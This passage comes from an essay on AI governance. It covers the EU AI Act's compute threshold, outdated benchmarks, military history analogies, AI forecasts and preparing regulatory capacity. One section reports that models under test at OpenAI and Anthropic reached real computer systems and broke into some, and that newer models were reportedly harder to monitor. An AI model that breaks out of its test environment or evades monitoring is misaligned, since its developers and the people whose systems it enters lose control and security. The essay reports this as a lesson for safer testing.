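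GPT-5 was probably still above the threshold, but it shows that a more capable model can use less training compute than a weaker one. Epoch AI's finding covers only the final training run, though, and OpenAI was spending more on experiments, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation overall. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had chosen a smaller model partly because it was short of time, and expected later models to use more training compute again. If that is right, GPT-5 is weaker evidence against the threshold than it first appears.

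The threshold does not count computation done while people are using a model. A model can use more of this computation by reasoning for longer before it answers or by trying a problem several times. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can check its answers. Twenty independent attempts give it an 88 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, with no further training. This works less well when answers are hard to check or when the model makes the same mistake each time.

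Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists three other ways to get a powerful model without crossing a threshold: training a smaller existing model further, reusing parts of other models, and enlarging an existing model. He still considers the threshold a useful first check. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would cover more of the models the rules are meant for, but regulators would have to define "long reasoning", and developers might design their models to avoid meeting the definition.

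### Whether to move it

The threshold may be too high to catch efficient new models, but many people think it is too low. Erben and colleagues say that the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate they grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold that caught only the leading models in 2023 soon catches ordinary ones too. Their projections of how many models would exceed the threshold by August 2026 vary widely, with some in the hundreds. They recommended raising it to 10²⁶, reviewing it twice a year and focusing on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

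Regulators can't rely for long on a single threshold both to see each new advance early and to catch every model that can do a particular dangerous thing. They should raise the threshold as training runs grow for the first purpose, but lower it as algorithms improve for the second.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. But the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years about the dangers of AI, also supports revising it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. In September, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

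CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* objects more broadly that rules based on training compute may lock in one way of making AI and may not track the real risk. The 2025 paper, by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, had support from Amazon, Microsoft and others, though CERRE, a Brussels research centre, says its sponsors are not responsible for the content. The objection is not decisive, because the compute threshold is not the Act's only test. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold the strictest duties, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of 60 independent scientists, and it can change the threshold through a simpler procedure than a new law.

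The threshold is therefore a defensible first filter, because it takes few resources to apply and does not have to be right about every model. The argument that regulators can revise it is weaker. By the spring of 2026 they had known for at least a year that it was becoming outdated, and the power to revise it helps only if they use it. Meanwhile, a low threshold could make 36 evaluators divide their time among dozens of models, including old ones that probably pose little danger.

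Israel's planning before 1973 is a close military parallel. Its officers treated Egyptian air power as the main sign of danger, but Sadat found a way to attack without it, just as AI developers found a way to improve their models without ever larger pre-training. The parallel shows why one good indicator can fail suddenly. But Sadat was deliberately avoiding Israel's strength, while OpenAI seems to have wanted a better product quickly. The AI Act also has a second way to identify a dangerous model, whereas Israel's war plans all relied on the promised warning.

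### Tests that models outgrew

Regulators who want to look beyond training compute need good tests of what a model can do, but these tests have gone out of date even faster than the compute threshold. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. In METR's table of January 2026, this "time horizon" was about one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already at least reached.

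METR does not have enough very long tasks. They are expensive to make because somebody has to do each one to find out how long it takes, so a month-long task takes a month of skilled work. Testers had assumed that hard tasks would stay hard long enough for them to write new ones. METR now warns readers about results at the top of its scale, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can work alone for a week still has no good answer.

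Another assumption was that models failed coding tests because they could not program well enough to pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, marked automatically by running tests on the model's code. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

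Faulty tests matter more as models improve. Suppose that every model fails all 82 of these problems. For an early model that fails 350 of the 500, the faulty tests account for 23 per cent of its failures, and nobody is likely to notice them. For a later model that fails only 100 on the same test, they account for 82 per cent, so most of its failures reflect mistakes in the test rather than in the model's answers.

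The two faults also partly hide each other. Problems that a model has seen before raise its score, while faulty tests lower it, so the total can look plausible. The Mark 14 torpedo's faults concealed one another similarly. OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and The Decoder reported that the company wanted to retire it. OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits if people blame the test for the models' failures. It also examined only problems that models often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers. An independent audit of the problems that models pass would be useful.

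Weak peacetime testing explains both cases fairly well. A test can keep producing precise numbers after it has stopped measuring anything useful, and the people who rely on it have little reason to check. But the US Navy could have found the Mark 14 torpedo's faults once and repaired them for good, whereas AI systems keep improving, so testers have to keep replacing tests that worked well a year or two earlier.

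### When a test reached the outside world

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had reached real computer systems outside the tests and had broken into some of them. Older models mostly answered questions or acted in simple simulations, so testers could assume that whatever happened in a test would stay there, and could worry less about sealing it off. Both companies paused some of their work on capable models while they strengthened their safeguards.

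The problem with these evaluations was that too much in them was real, so firing ranges are a better comparison than military exercises, which usually mislead because too little in them is real. Armies keep people well away from firing ranges because they assume some shells will go astray. An AI evaluation likewise needs barriers that still hold if the model does something the testers did not expect.

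The disclosures also became an early test of the AI Act's new powers. According to Uuk, by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

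## How far the military comparison holds for AI, and what to prepare

The failures of AI rules and tests resemble some military failures, but officials can easily draw the wrong lesson from a resemblance. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu. Health officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped in December, after some of them developed a rare paralysis.

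The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May discussed this case in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book on how officials use history. They advised officials to sort their beliefs about the present into what is known, unclear and presumed, then list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one before drawing a lesson. The 1976 virus looked related to the 1918 virus, but it had not spread beyond the base, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread.

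As of 2026, AI models have improved quickly, and a few private companies build the best ones. It is unclear how fast other organisations will change their work to use them. Many rules are based on the assumption that developers will train, test and sell the next systems much as they do the present ones.

### Foch and the aeroplane

A letter about AI in The Guardian in April 2026 cited Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies in 1918. Before the First World War, Foch supposedly called aeroplanes interesting toys of no military value. Citing him this way is a weak use of military history, and the quotation is doubtful.

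citacoes.in's *Frases de Ferdinand Foch* traces the wording about toys only as far as a popular science book of 1998. *Air Power*, a collection of aviation quotations, has Foch calling aviation fine as a sport but worthless in war. It dates the remark to 1911 and gives no source. The most detailed version places it in September 1910, at the French army's first manoeuvres with aircraft. Foch had followed an air race around north-eastern France the month before, and he told a representative of the newspaper behind it that all this was sport and its value to the army was zero. The reference given for that version is Marc Bloch's *L'étrange défaite*, a book about the defeat of 1940, so the evidence is second-hand and thirty years late. Foch may well have said something of the kind, but probably not in the words people usually quote.

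Even if the remark is genuine, it would not show what the French army thought. According to IRSEM (2025), a French military research institute, the war ministry was paying for aviation projects and created a military pilot's licence in 1911, and the French army was the first in the world to train pilots. A French text on the manoeuvres of autumn 1911, reproduced by asoublies1418.fr, calls aeroplanes as indispensable to armies as guns or rifles. *Air Power* also credits Foch, again without a source, with warning that soldiers always imagine the next war will be like the last.

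Bradley Fiske, the American officer who put a telescopic sight on a ship in 1892, is a better example. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that he wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The Russians jammed Japanese ships' radios that year. Fiske was one of the US Navy's keenest users of electricity and had more than 130 inventions, so hostility to new technology does not explain his mistake.

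But neither man's error shows that people who doubt AI today are wrong, since other people were right to doubt the ram and the electric death ray. The Cercle Maréchal Foch's *De Gamelin à Leclerc, ou de « l'étrange défaite » à la victoire finale* (2026) compares the present with 1940 as another time when new technology could destroy old certainties, but that description would fit most decades since the railway.

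### What AI planners share with peacetime armies

Regulators have to hire staff and write laws for systems that nobody can test yet, as officers in the 1920s had to plan for weapons that did not exist. Much of the expert advice comes from companies that sell the models and run many of the tests. The Bureau of Ordnance likewise judged its own torpedo. Officials also rely on indirect measures of danger, such as training compute and benchmark scores, which become less reliable as developers change their methods.

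The remedies for weak weapons testing therefore suit AI as well: independent repeat trials and a standard of failure set beforehand. A measure such as a compute threshold should also expire on a fixed date unless somebody shows that it still works.

### Where the comparison fails

Armies can go twenty years without a major war, while people use AI every day. If a product handles 100 million conversations a day and a fault affects one in a million, the fault will appear about 100 times a day, and the developer can find it within hours. Memex's *Wednesday 29 April, 2026* (2026), a commentator's blog post, relays the argument that people learn how to govern most uses of a technology by using it, so oncologists may know more about AI in cancer care than a central regulator. Everyday uses of AI are therefore much easier to correct than a peacetime doctrine. But AI developers are still in the position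 of a peacetime army when a fault matters only if a skilled criminal attempts a rare kind of attack, because years of ordinary conversations may not reveal it.

Private ownership is a second difference. Memex points out that only states had nuclear weapons, whereas AI belongs to giant corporations. An admiral could order a live test of a torpedo, but a regulator has to obtain the legal power to test a model and then find people able to do it. Governments therefore know less about AI models than the armed forces knew about their own weapons. Unlike the Bureau of Ordnance, AI companies have competitors, which helps somewhat. A rival or an outside researcher may publish a fault that the developer would rather hide, and customers can leave. But customers will mostly notice faults that affect them, and a company may do too little to prevent harm to everybody else.

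AI also changes faster than most weapons did. This makes the problem worse than the one armies faced, because a rule can go out of date while lawmakers are still negotiating it. But testers get a new model every few months and can learn from each one, while an officer who made a forecast in 1925 might wait until 1940 to see whether it was right. Technical details are therefore safer in standards that officials can rewrite quickly than in a law.

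The most important difference may be that some AI failures would leave no chance to recover. The US Navy lost four large carriers in 1942 and built more. France could not recover by itself after its defeat in 1940, but its allies came back four years later. If an AI failure were worldwide and irreversible, there would be nobody outside it to help. People disagree strongly about whether such a failure is likely or even possible. If it is possible, Michael Howard's advice to be able to correct mistakes quickly is not enough, and governments need some protection in place beforehand. His advice still works well for ordinary failures, such as a biased hiring program.

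Finally, unlike tanks, AI may help people plan for its own use. A model can suggest tests, look for loopholes in a draft rule or check thousands of incident reports. A small regulator could gain a great deal from this, though criminals and companies looking for loopholes will have the same help. A model used to test another may also miss faults that the two share, especially if the same company trained both. Regulators would do well to use models from several developers and have people check a random sample of the results.

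### The case for slow change

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a path similar to electricity's. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads to many different uses and depends on other inventions for much of its value. They argue that scholars usually compare AI with the wrong kind of military technology, such as aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons, which have a limited set of uses.

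Factories show why this takes so long. An owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved very little. The big gains came after each machine had its own motor, which let owners rearrange the whole factory. Practical dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not transform American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

Armed forces adopted electricity unevenly too. The dates for radio come from Ding and Dafoe:

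| Step | Navies | Air forces |
|---|---|---|
| Hertz demonstrates radio waves | 1888 | 1888 |
| First military equipment | 1900, in the British fleet | 1916–18 |
| First use in war | 1904–05 | First World War, very ineffectively |
| Wide use | 1914, in the Royal Navy | 1938, in Germany |
| Years from demonstration to wide use | 26 | 50 |

The US Navy had the chance to adopt radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to make full use of it, partly because captains did not want orders from the shore. Submarines, which had far fewer uses, spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet.

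People also guessed wrong about what electricity would do. Between 1889 and 1911, magazines predicted machines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield and waves of electricity that would burn everything for hundreds of miles. Electricity instead changed war through communications, searchlights, centrally controlled guns and, much later, radar. It also made factories more productive. Ding and Dafoe therefore think people pay too much attention to autonomous weapons and too little to AI's effects on logistics, intelligence and industry.

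Ding and Dafoe also expect countries with many trained AI engineers to keep their lead, because an army can buy one radio or one AI model without knowing how to use the technology throughout its forces. Russia lacked Britain's strong electrical industry. Its submarines were close to Britain's in quality, but one of its two armies at Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read marching orders that the Russians sent by radio, and captured about 100,000 men. Some scholars instead expect commercial AI to narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, since anyone can buy it.

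Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI takes as long as electricity did, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. This is a rough guess based on one case, and they warn that AI differs from electricity and that new technologies may be spreading faster than they used to. Some of their comparisons are also loose. Their example of the army's late adoption of electric firing is an electrically powered machine gun of the 1960s, which is very different from the naval system of 1914. Electricity also needed power stations and wiring, while a new AI model can reach millions of existing computers in a day.

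Their point about organisations has held up better than their predicted date. Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, says in its *How the UK will fight wars in the age of ‘killer robots’* (2026) that some of the British forces' essential programs are decades old and do not connect to one another. The Ministry of Defence has to modernise them before it can add AI. But American commanders used Claude to help choose targets in Iran without rebuilding their army first, so some uses will plainly arrive long before the 2050s.

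The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case about the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and getting people to adopt those products. A laboratory can make a breakthrough in months, but hospitals and courts still have to work out when they can trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They still consider AI important, and they too compare it with electricity.

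### The case for sudden change

Other people expect AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and that progress might then become explosive. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues developed this idea into a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI first takes over programming at a leading company and then most of its research.

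How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the work it does not accelerate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes 80 per cent of research ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 days would then take 28, with 20 of them spent on the unchanged part, so research would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80 per cent instantly, the project would take 20 days. If AI made 95 per cent of the work ten times faster, the project would take 14.5 days. People who expect sudden change think the unchanged part will shrink, because AI will learn to choose experiments in addition to writing code. Sceptics reply that running the experiments takes time and scarce computers.

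Both sides could be partly right. AI could improve very quickly inside a few laboratories while most hospitals and armies adopted it slowly. Slow adoption would give workers and institutions time to adjust, but it would offer much less protection against misuse, because a group of hackers needs no new doctrine. A dangerous accident could also happen inside one of the laboratories. Evidence that ordinary businesses are slow to reorganise therefore does not settle how soon governments need to prepare for the worst cases.

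### What forecasters expect

Current forecasts differ greatly, partly because they concern different events. In May 2026, The Decoder reported dates given by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Metaculus collects predictions from the public, and the figures here come from its July 2026 list. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

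| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI outdoes strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Specialists | The same event | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

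The condition in the last two rows matters because the specialists gave the event an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100, and 2050 is their median date if it does. Their forecast therefore implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. Clark has unusually good information about current systems, but his company benefits if people believe AI systems will soon be very powerful.

Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The typical superforecaster said 2035 and the typical specialist said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

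Forecasts about replacing people at work have often been wrong in the opposite direction, expecting change too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. These cases are famous, so they can't be used to estimate how often each mistake occurs. But they are a reason to separate forecasts of test results from forecasts of practical use, and to distrust a plan that depends on one date.

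### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, suggests what governments could do in the meantime. Winter and Bullock think transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within about ten years, and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks if governments act sensibly. But nobody knows when it will come or which rules it will need, and competent institutions take a long time to build.

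Governments that regulate AI too early may stifle useful work or put bad rules into law, but if they wait until the danger is obvious, they may not have time to hire and train the people they need. Winter and Bullock oppose leaving this to the market, because competition can push companies to neglect safety and much of the harm would fall on others. They also reject strict precaution, because it could drive development abroad and gives little guidance about what to restrict.

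They recommend building the capacity to regulate before deciding how strictly to use it. Governments would:

- require developers to report on their most advanced models;
- protect employees who warn officials about serious risks;
- share information about dangerous abilities with close allies;
- write legal definitions that officials can update quickly;
- develop the skills to test models before release;
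- set voluntary standards for protecting models from theft.

Britain's "shadow factories" were similar: the state paid for them and private firms managed them. Ding and Dafoe mention that electrical manufacturers ran some of them and helped expand aircraft production. The government paid for the ability to build more aircraft, much as Winter and Bullock want it to pay for the ability to regulate.

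Winter and Bullock are too confident in claiming that AI companies would bear only a negligible burden. Companies pay nothing directly when governments hire experts, but compulsory tests could delay a product by weeks. Winter and Bullock also say that nearly any government action that improves the odds even slightly would be worth its cost. That argument would justify almost any programme, but governments have a limited number of skilled people, and a useless reporting rule can keep them from more valuable work.

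A government could also abuse flexible powers to favour a friendly company or punish one that criticised it. Clear legal limits and expiry dates would reduce this risk, but they would also slow the response. People who trust their government less will reasonably want tighter limits, even if they agree with others about AI.

The capacity may also decay or go unused. The Royal Navy had learned to protect convoys by 1918 but had lost most of that ability by 1939. Fiske complained in the 1890s that men who became good at electrical work in the navy left for civilian jobs, and AI companies can outbid governments for testers in the same way. The EU can update its compute threshold without a new law, but was slow to do so. People who fear very fast change may find radical optionality too weak, because it assumes that officials will notice the danger and act in time.

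### An example with invented costs

Suppose a government can choose one of three policies, and AI progress will be either slow or fast. The numbers are invented and include the cost of the policy and the harm it fails to prevent.

| Policy | Cost in the slow future | Cost in the fast future |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for present systems | 2 | 20 |
| Rules for one forecast of advanced AI | 12 | 3 |
| Flexible capacity | 5 | 7 |

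Rules written for present AI systems do little harm if the technology changes little, but they are disastrous if it changes a lot. Rules written for one forecast work very well if that forecast comes true. Flexible capacity is never the best policy in hindsight, but it avoids very bad results whatever happens.

If *p* is the chance of the fast future, the average costs are:

- 2 + 18*p* for rules for present systems;
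- 12 − 9*p* for rules for one forecast;
- 5 + 2*p* for flexible capacity.

Flexible capacity costs less than rules for present systems when 5 + 2*p* is less than 2 + 18*p*, or when *p* is above 3/16 (about 19 per cent). It costs less than rules for one forecast when *p* is below 7/11 (about 64 per cent). The government can therefore choose it without an exact forecast. Two ministers who put the chance of a fast future at 25 and 60 per cent should both choose flexible capacity.

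This result depends on converting the capacity into working rules in time. If the conversion comes too late and flexible capacity therefore costs 16 in the fast future instead of 7, its average cost becomes 5 + 11*p*.

| Chance of the fast future | Rules for present systems | Rules for one forecast | Flexible capacity, in time | Flexible capacity, too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
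| 30% | 7.4 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| 70% | 14.6 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 12.7 |

Late capacity is never the cheapest choice, because it beats rules for present systems only when *p* is above 43 per cent and beats rules for one forecast only when *p* is below 35 per cent. If the government has an even chance of converting in time, the cost in the fast future averages 11.5, so flexible capacity is cheapest only when *p* is between about 26 and 45 per cent.

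The example leaves out that a government can combine policies, and that its forecast of advanced AI could be wrong in a way that makes the second policy cost far more than 3. An average is also a poor guide if the 20 stands for something nobody could recover from. A government that worried mainly about the worst result would choose flexible capacity if it could convert in time, because the highest cost would then be 7. If it expected to be late, it would choose rules for one forecast, whose highest cost is 12.

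### Preparing to act in time

Governments can shorten the conversion by agreeing beforehand which test result would lead to stricter rules, who would confirm it and what companies would then have to do. Officials should also draft the emergency rules in advance and practise bringing them into force, as the RAF practised interceptions at Biggin Hill before its radar stations were ready. A regulator could give its staff a fictional report of a dangerous model and time how long they take to obtain the evidence, test the model and issue an order.

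The money should come from new funding where possible. Paying for AI specialists by dismissing the inspectors who check present systems would repeat the trade Kuo warns armies against. Some protections are worth having before any trigger, because they are useful in both futures and adding them after a disaster would be too late. Companies should already be guarding their most capable models against theft and isolating dangerous tests from the outside world.

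If the practice run takes nine months and leading models change every three, the government cannot rely on writing its rules after the warning. It would have to shorten the process or put more of the rules into force now.
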